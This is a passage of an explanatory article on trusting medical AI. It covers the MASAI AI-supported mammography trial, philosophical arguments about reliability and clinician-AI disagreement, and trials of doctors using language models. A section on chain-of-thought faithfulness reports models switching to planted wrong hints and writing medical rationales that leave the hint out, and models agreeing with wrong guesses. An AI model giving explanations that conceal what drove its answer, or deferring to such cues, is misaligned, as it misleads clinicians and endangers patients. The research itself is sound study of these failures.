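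These measures also take time. Senoner's radiologists spent about ten seconds on each X-ray, so a 30-second wait would make each reading roughly four times as long. With some systems, clinicians have no chance to decide first, as when a sepsis alert flags a patient nobody was worried about. Reading the chart before acting on the alert, as Duke's nurses did, can still provide some independent evidence.

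*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that verification is a more reliable way to make AI safe to use than explanation, partly because explanations can make it harder for users to detect errors. A clinician might verify an output by repeating a blood test, examining the patient again or asking for a CT scan. This works well for a suspicious spot on an X-ray, but less well for a prediction that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, because there may be nothing to check until it happens.

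Warnings can also help if they are specific. Telling Jabbour's clinicians that AI can be biased might have made them more cautious, but they still would not have known which outputs to reject, and they might have begun to doubt the standard model too. A warning about patients over 80 would have been much more useful, but someone would first have had to test the model on patients of different ages. Jabbour recommends that researchers test for bias this way before hospitals start using a model.

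## AI in breast cancer screening

London argued that hospitals could adopt a black box if trials compared it with existing care and measured what happened to patients. Few medical AI systems have gone through such a trial, but Transpara, a commercial neural network for breast cancer screening, has. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard screening or to screening in which radiologists also used Transpara. Outside researchers cannot inspect Transpara's code, and MASAI is the strongest test so far of using a medical AI system based only on its results.

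### How AI scores decided who read a mammogram

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because one may miss a cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that radiologists are in short supply and that double reading requires them to interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that most needed a second reader.

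Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. Transpara gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10:

| Score | Risk of cancer | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | No |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | Yes |
| 10 | High | Two | Yes |

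Radiologists could see Transpara's score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on its marks. A radiologist always decided whether to clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it. Transpara also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

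In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Cancer is rare among women with low scores and much more common among those with a score of 10. A radiologist who knows this has a functional understanding of the score, and can be slower to suspect cancer when it is low and look harder when it is high.

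### Results

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table combines these figures with those of Hernström and colleagues.

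| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI detected more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false positives. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had shown the same reduction in readings.

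In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the difference as a reduction. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading, which they defined beforehand as ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The trial narrowly met that criterion.

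Most of the improvement in sensitivity would have appeared even if AI had not prevented any interval cancers. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates work out at 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. If there had been 93 interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%.

That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period. Some of the difference may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those is overtreatment.

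The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. AI support did not increase detection of the least aggressive non-invasive cancers (three in each group). Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 found with AI support and 67 in the control group. AI support also found 16 triple-negative cancers, a more dangerous type, compared with 6 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* suggests that the extra cancers reflect a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may well be right, but MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and results from the next round of screening would help settle the question.

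### What the trial does not cover

MASAI tested one version of Transpara on images from one model of scanner, with mostly very experienced radiologists. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards, about 2% in this trial. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so its results could not be compared between racial or ethnic groups.

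Even the same version of the software can give a different share of high scores in another screening programme. Transpara's settings should give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% got one. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran the same version on 117,709 earlier examinations from Norway, and 10.1% scored 10. The Norwegian programme used a different manufacturer's scanners and did not invite women under 50, and either could have contributed to the difference. A hospital that copied MASAI's rules might therefore need more second readings than the Swedish hospitals did.

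Larsen and colleagues also tested a newer version, which became available to clinics in December 2024. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. But 11 of those cancers dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one, and among 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 while 24 fell below it. An update that performs better on average may therefore still miss some cancers that the old version caught.

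Changing how radiologists work with the AI could matter as much as changing the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists could not see the AI's results. A case with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues report that this study and a Hungarian one found 4–5% more cancers when AI supplemented a single reader, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that different software and the way MASAI showed radiologists the scores and marks may explain the gap. MASAI cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of one or two readers, because the AI group had all three.

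Radiologists may also need time to learn to work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the detection rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. These rates and the final totals imply roughly 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000 among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had grown used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more. But detection without AI also fell, so part of the widening gap may be due to chance.

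### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Using Transpara because of the MASAI results fits reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably yields true beliefs. For instance, a nurse can be justified in believing a reliable thermometer's reading without knowing how it measures temperature. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this idea to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue, for example, that if a system calculates chemotherapy doses reliably, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though nobody can follow the calculation.

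They call this position computational reliabilism and take its formal definition from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. The definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the system is unreliable but has been lucky so far)

For example, a program that guesses at random between two diagnoses has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about five patients in a row, but its sixth answer is still no better than a coin toss. A good record therefore counts only if there is reason to think it was not luck. Durán and Formanek propose four kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

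- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with real data. MASAI did the latter by checking for cancer in tissue samples and medical records.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers test whether a result depends on the model's core features or is only a product of its simplifications.
- **A history of successes and failures.** This includes how well people have designed, coded and run such systems before.
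- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results. Durán and Jongsma consider this especially important in medicine.

MASAI provides excellent validation but says little about robustness, because it used one scanner and one version of the software.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace this kind of evidence. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain a black box, a doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap is accurate, but the second program may be as opaque as the first. Explaining it with a third program would raise the same problem again.

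This argument works against post-hoc explanations but not against interpretable models. The graphs in Caruana's pneumonia model contain everything that determines its predictions, so there is no second program to check. Durán and Jongsma also write at one point that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this seems to contradict Durán and Jongsma's main claim.

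Reliabilists also have to specify which process is reliable, a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. MASAI supports the reliability of experienced radiologists using Transpara under certain rules, which is a different process from Transpara alone. In the Norwegian data, only about 6% of examinations with a score of 10 involved a cancer that doctors found at screening or within two years. A score of 10 therefore justifies believing that a woman's risk is well above average, but not that she has cancer.

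### Acting on a reliable output

Durán and Jongsma accept that being justified in believing an output does not justify acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that correctly warns that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm, but its reliability does not determine which of them is right.

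Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests, because an algorithm's output may contain a value judgement. A recommendation of chemotherapy may rest on the assumption that a longer life is worth a certain amount of pain, which neither the doctor nor the patient can check. Screening also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many healthy women to recall for each additional cancer found. MASAI's radiologists could see the score and make that decision themselves, but it would have been built into the output of a program that returned only "recall" or "clear".

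Véliz and colleagues also object that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine one that has correctly learned that cancers tend to be more serious in a neighbourhood with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may overestimate the danger to people who live there, and some of them may have unnecessary surgery. Such overtreatment is hard to notice, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, can reveal it.

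A test of accuracy counts every cancer confirmed by biopsy as a success, including one that would never have harmed the patient. The MASAI trial could reveal possible overtreatment only because it had a randomly assigned control group, in which doctors diagnosed 65 fewer cancers over the same period.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say they never meant their list of indicators to be complete. Trust comes in degrees, and new indicators can add to it. They accept Grote's suggestion that a system could also estimate how uncertain it is about each output. In their view, doctors do not need to be programmers, but they should at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. Doctors should also watch for a decline in their own skills.

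This is a good answer to the complaint about lapsed reliability, since randomised trials and regular checks could be added to the list. But it also makes the theory less informative. If any evidence can count and trust comes in degrees, a hospital still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which computational reliabilism does not specify.

### Averages and individual patients

A harder objection is that a system's reliability is an average, while a doctor treats one person at a time. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* argues that a doctor can't infer anything about an individual case from how well an algorithm separates sick from healthy people across a test population.

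MASAI's results varied by breast density, cancer type and age. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, compared with 80.5% for all women screened with AI. Sensitivity did not improve for cancers still confined to where they began. Radiologists using AI found 31 lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 found without AI, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Women aged 60 and over had more false alarms in the AI group than in the control group.

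Averages can still inform judgments about individuals. In the Norwegian data, about 1 in 16 examinations with a score of 10 involved a cancer within two years, compared with about 1 in 860 with a score of 7 or less. A doctor who knows only a woman's score should be far more concerned by a 10 than by a 7 or less. If the doctor also knows that she has very dense breasts, figures for women with the same score and density are more informative. But each additional detail leaves fewer similar women to count, and eventually there are none. The doctor then has to rely on examining the patient and her images.

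### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* notes that two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning and may discover each other's mistakes. A radiologist cannot do this with Transpara when it gives a mammogram a score of 10 and the radiologist sees nothing wrong. Transpara marks the areas where it detected something suspicious, but the radiologist cannot ask why it marked them or point out what it missed.

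Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, treat this as a case of peer disagreement. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes their definition of peer disagreement as a dispute between two equally competent parties. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist deciding how much weight to give an algorithm that classifies the same skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, quote their view that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But it may also have learned mistakes that those experts share.

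Past disagreements between radiologists and AI are a better guide. Larsen and colleagues ran Transpara on mammograms that the Norwegian radiologists had already read without AI, so their data show how often cancer was later diagnosed when the two disagreed. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 11,321 examinations in which screening found no cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer within two years after 90 of these, or 1 in 126. When the score was 7 or less and screening found no cancer, the rate was about 1 in 1,300.

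A radiologist who sees nothing on a mammogram with a score of 10 therefore has a good reason to look again but not to defer automatically. Recalling everyone with a score of 10, and nobody else, would have meant 11,963 recalls and at most 732 cancers found. The Norwegian radiologists found 737 with 3,808 recalls. (The 732 is a maximum because some of the 90 later cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.)

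Radiologists in the MASAI trial often overruled the AI. They were told to recall every woman it flagged as extra high risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged, leaving about 400 who were not recalled. Hernström and colleagues credit such decisions with keeping false alarms low. The low recall rate is also evidence against wholesale over-reliance on high scores, but it does not show how many of the 400 decisions were right. Determining that would require counting the cancers later diagnosed in these women.

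The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose another answer, a "rule of disagreement" under which a doctor whose diagnosis differs from the AI's must get a second doctor's opinion. Pozzi and colleagues object that this may take too long in an emergency, and that the second doctor may only add a third opinion. Delay is less of a problem in screening, where MASAI's consensus meetings did something similar. Radiologists used them for 3.8% of women screened with AI and 3.7% of those screened without it, so the AI did not create many more disputes. However, a second radiologist who has also seen the AI's score is not a fully independent check on it.

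Pozzi and colleagues think a disagreement can be useful even if nobody resolves it. In their example, an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The doctor has spoken to the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding, while the AI has compared the case with many others. After seeing the AI's recommendation, the doctor might choose a short course of treatment instead. Compromise is harder in screening because a radiologist has to either recall a woman or clear her, but a recall lets doctors gather more evidence before making a diagnosis.

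Agreement between a doctor and an AI system can also be misleading. Pozzi and colleagues describe "false confirmation", in which both make the same mistake and the agreement makes the doctor more confident. Requiring a second opinion only when they disagree would never catch this. It was a particular danger in MASAI, where about 92% of the women in the AI group had a low or intermediate score and only one radiologist, so usually nobody else could notice a cancer that radiologist missed. The trial's main result is reassuring because such mistakes would have appeared as interval cancers, which did not increase.

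### Whether AI can be an authority

Some philosophers would settle disagreements by asking whether the AI is an epistemic authority, a source whose judgement people should accept in place of their own. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that if an AI system is better than doctors at reaching medical verdicts, doctors are obliged to align their verdicts with it. They also worry that this would conflict with patient-centred care.

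Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny that AI can be an epistemic authority. On their view, doctors have authority because they know how to use medicine's scientific method, which looks for causes, while machine learning finds only correlations. An accurate AI system would then be a useful tool, like a stethoscope or an MRI scanner, but doctors would have no duty to defer to it.

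Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument is weak for mammograms. Radiologists also find tumours by recognising patterns, and a biopsy can check either a radiologist's finding or the AI's. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves cite randomised trials as one way medicine fills gaps in its knowledge of causes. MASAI, a randomised trial, showed that AI support causes radiologists to find more cancers, although it did not show what the network detects. Their argument is stronger for choosing treatments, where a correlation can lead to the wrong decision, as the asthma patients in the pneumonia database illustrate.

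Pozzi and colleagues object to the idea of authority itself. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, in which an authority's opinion gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Treating an AI system as an authority in this sense would mean ignoring what the doctor has seen, and letting the doctor overrule it automatically would waste the system's contribution. The Norwegian figures support their objection, since a score of 10 was worth taking seriously but was a poor substitute for the radiologists' own reading.

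*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, an interview study, found a similar attitude among obstetricians and midwives considering AI that interprets recordings of a baby's heartbeat. They were willing to take its output into account if it was reliable and they understood its limitations. They did not expect it to be infallible or regard it as an authority that should replace their own judgment.

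## Language models that show their reasoning

Transpara only turns a mammogram into a score from 1 to 10, and MASAI tested a single version of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much harder to test because a doctor can ask any question about any patient, in any wording, and often add a scan or a table of blood results. Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of what doctors might ask.

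The same question can also get different answers. A language model builds its answer one short piece of text at a time. At each step, the network gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model recommends the right drug for a patient 80% of the time and one particular wrong drug 20% of the time. Two doctors who ask the same question will then get different recommendations 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Companies also update their models often, which can change the answer.

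Unlike Sepsis Watch, a language model can give a fluent rationale with its answer. The rationale seems to offer mechanistic understanding because it appears to describe the steps that led from the patient's symptoms to the diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether such rationales describe the steps the model actually took.

### What clinicians use and what they ask

The best-documented system is OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that answers medical questions and cites journal articles. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes its use by 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Between January 2024 and June 2026, monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 physicians in early 2026, more than 80% said they used some form of AI at work,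 and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

Only 13.9% of the questions to OpenEvidence were about diagnosis. A French-language article on the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% were about treatment and that 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, were outside the doctor's own field. Clinicians therefore often consult the system on subjects where they are least able to notice a mistake.

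### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so these steps, unlike a post-hoc explanation, can influence the answer, and they often make it more accurate. But the written steps may not match the network's calculations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects how the system reached its answer.

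Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the network by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and tested three commercial models from 2025, which normally got between 86% and 92% of the questions right. When the hint was wrong, the results were:

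| Model | Gave the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Most explanations for these wrong answers gave medical reasons and left out the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint much more often, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other models.

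In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to support each step with a quotation from the question. They blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer. They interpret this as a sign that many of the stated steps had not led to the answer. This evidence is weaker, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. A doctor who had used all four clues might well reach the same diagnosis without the silver hair.

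*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a short account of a long calculation has to leave things out and may still be correct. *Lie to Me* (2026), which uses six kinds of hint, notes that more explicit hints may both change more answers and be mentioned more often in the reasoning. The percentages in the table therefore apply to one blunt kind of hint, and newer models may behave differently.

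Even so, the result is useful to a doctor who types "I think this is a pulmonary embolism, do you agree?" Suppose the doctor's guess has a 70% chance of being right, and the model agrees with every right guess and 80% of wrong ones, as Claude did with hints. The model's agreement then raises the chance that the guess is right only to 74% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80)). If the doctor leaves the guess out of the question and a model that is right 90% of the time independently gives the same diagnosis, the chance rises to at least 95%. A tentative guess is probably a weaker hint than a line announcing the correct answer, so the real difference may be smaller. But the doctor can choose to leave the guess out without understanding the network's internal steps.

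Written reasoning may also become less available. Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

### Whether displayed reasoning makes doctors defer

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing users an AI's reasoning can encourage them to defer to it for bad reasons. Their November paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

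Lack and colleagues begin with the language of written reasoning, in which a model seems to consider a possibility, reconsider the evidence and change its mind. This makes the system look as if it thinks, and so as if it could take over a judgement. They do not claim that this alone makes people defer, since people also think and nobody would ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. Users defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and computers' reputation for precision and objectivity encourages that belief.

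Users may then assume that a system that does well at one task is competent at others. A doctor who has seen a model detect pneumonia on chest scans may trust it with rarer diseases. The assumption is reasonable for a radiologist, whose skills rest on general medical training, but it may be false for the model. Lack and colleagues agree with London that trust should come from clinical studies, and they want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models for reasons.

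Much of their evidence concerns explanations other than written reasoning. They cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This example of deference does not show how often written reasoning has the same effect.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results from a randomised experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

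| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. That may be true in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but not with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. They gained over the plain diagnosis by following correct diagnoses slightly more often and by receiving more of them, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when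 it wrote out its steps.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of GPT-4's output, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The experiment therefore gives little support to the fear that written reasoning makes doctors follow more wrong advice, but it does not show that reasoning helps them reject it.

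### Trials of doctors using language models

Several randomised trials have compared doctors with and without a language model on written cases. The table uses figures collected in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), except for the 2024 trial, whose figures come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The trials scored answers differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

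| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without it |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the procedure | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 (60 physicians) | 43% | 71% | Not reported here |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 (97 participants) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

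The doctors in the third trial, in Pakistan, had taken a course on using AI. In the 2024 trial, both groups could use their normal reference sources, which may be why the model added so little. Bentegeac and colleagues did not give the group without AI any such sources. Goh's group later tested decisions about patient care in a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026). Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

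The model alone did better than doctors using it in the trials that tested both. Bentegeac and colleagues found one reason. GPT-5 suggested the right answer in 178 cases where the participant's first answer was wrong, but participants corrected only 85 of these answers. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion, though GPT-5 probably gave correct suggestions for some of the 69, which could not have misled participants.

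Wrong advice did much more harm in a trial where researchers planted it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes this trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

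If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each of them. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. General training in the weaknesses of language models did not fully protect them.

A more specific warning seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians also worked on six cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. Each rating was the average of three other language models' judgements. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

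The coloured light gave physicians some functional understanding of ChatGPT by showing which recommendations were likely to be wrong, but it gave them no information about how ChatGPT works. The light may work less well outside the trial because models trained on similar text may share mistakes that none of them would flag. Other models can probably detect an error planted by a researcher more easily.

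### Checking the sources

A doctor can anticipate errors by checking an answer against the sources it cites. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 questions and confirmed none as invented. They did not test whether the articles supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, reports that the system sometimes misinterpreted evidence it had cited accurately. In the first study, OpenEvidence also gave an average of 33 citations per question, far more than a doctor can read between two patients.

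Careful checking can also fail. Physicians in the CORA study often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one, even with the relevant sentences highlighted. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question.

They suggest that systems should warn users when a search has found little. This could be valuable, because CORA's software classified the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45.5% of the questions in a large test set. A warning on the remaining answers would give doctors a reason to look elsewhere before reading any citations.

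### Limiting the model to tested tasks

London's proposal to restrict each system to the uses that trials support is hard to apply to a chatbot that accepts any question. A good result on one set of questions may be a poor predictor of results on another. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that OpenEvidence scored 100% on the American licensing exam but got fewer than 45% of harder questions right in an unpublished study. Most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions, while clinicians ask mainly about treatment and other decisions.

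A hospital or clinic can restrict the model's task by building the model into its own software. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has a tool called AI Consult that checks what a clinician enters at set points in a visit, such as when recording a diagnosis or choosing a treatment. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), it shows a green light if no action is needed, yellow for advice and red if the clinician has to review the decision. Its developers adapted it to Kenyan guidelines and local diseases. Clinicians can learn what a red light usually means much more easily than what to expect from an open-ended chatbot.

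Researchers can also test a restricted tool on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a team that included Penda staff, randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to use medical records with or without help from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. According to ReachMD, clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their cases, compared with 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. Better plans are a surrogate outcome, and here they did not lead to a measurable short-term benefit. The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but there is no comparable evidence for most of the questions that doctors type into a chatbot.

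### Learning from experience, and the effect of updates

Doctors could also learn a model's typical errors by using it, as doctors at Duke did when they began to recognize Sepsis Watch's false alarms. But a doctor would need to check roughly 450 answers to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. At ten a week, that would take most of a year, even if the doctor always found out which answers were wrong. Learning separate error rates for drug doses, rare diseases and pregnant patients would take several times as long.

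The company may update the model before the year is over. As with Transpara, a new version may be better on average but make mistakes that the old one did not, so a doctor who has learned one version's weaknesses may look for the wrong errors in the next. Published research also goes out of date. Spitzer's experiment appeared in April 2026 but tested GPT-4, while the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues appeared two months later and tested GPT-5. OpenEvidence changes continuously, so a test at one point in time may not apply later, according to the review of that system.

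A hospital can avoid this by keeping one version of a model until it has tested the next. Partly for this reason, Chanda and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights for the version of CORA that physicians tested. They consider keeping a fixed version necessary in routine care and say that services available only over the internet do not allow it. However, a hospital that keeps a fixed version may be using an older and less accurate model. It also has to keep the medical content current. A system like CORA can search new guidelines without any change to the model, but the hospital will need to do some retesting because the new guidelines will change some of the system's answers.

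### Judging a rationale on its medical merits

Doctors could judge a rationale as they would a colleague's argument, without considering whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong, and a good argument for a treatment is still good if its author first thought of the treatment for another reason.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma and a heart rate of 194. Without search tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine as the standard first treatment. With the tools, it found a warning that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of patients with asthma, and it recommended verapamil, the correct answer. A doctor can assess both rationales without knowing whether either is faithful to how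 the model reached its answer. The doctor can see that the first does not account for the patient's asthma, and can look up the warning cited in the second.

Clinicians can catch a model's errors when it shows its reasoning. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of kidney specialists and obstetricians, one participant noticed that the system had flagged a digestive disease although the patient's record showed none. The mistake was obvious because the system displayed the information behind its conclusion.

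Wrong answers can also come with convincing arguments. In a study by Yan and colleagues, three physicians compared o3's output with and without tools on 315 cases. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases and were more willing to adopt an answer when they trusted the reasoning, but they sometimes ranked wrong answers first. The ranking somewhat exaggerates over-reliance, because the physicians had to rank one of three answers first even if all were poor. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

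A rationale can mislead even when every statement in it is true. If a patient has three findings that suggest a blood clot and two that suggest pneumonia, a model's rationale can support the clot by mentioning only the first three. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint affects written reasoning through a slight bias that builds up over many steps. In that case, a doctor who checked each step might find nothing wrong. Doctors can guard against this by checking the patient's record for findings the rationale left out.

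Checking a rationale on its merits is therefore a sensible way to decide whether to accept a particular answer, even when the reasoning is unfaithful. It does not show how the model will respond to the next patient, or whether the doctor's own wording prompted the answer. It also depends on medical knowledge that the doctor may not have. A cardiologist would probably notice that the argument for adenosine left out the patient's asthma, but a dermatologist might not, and would do better to consult a cardiologist.

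## Laws that require clinicians to understand AI recommendations

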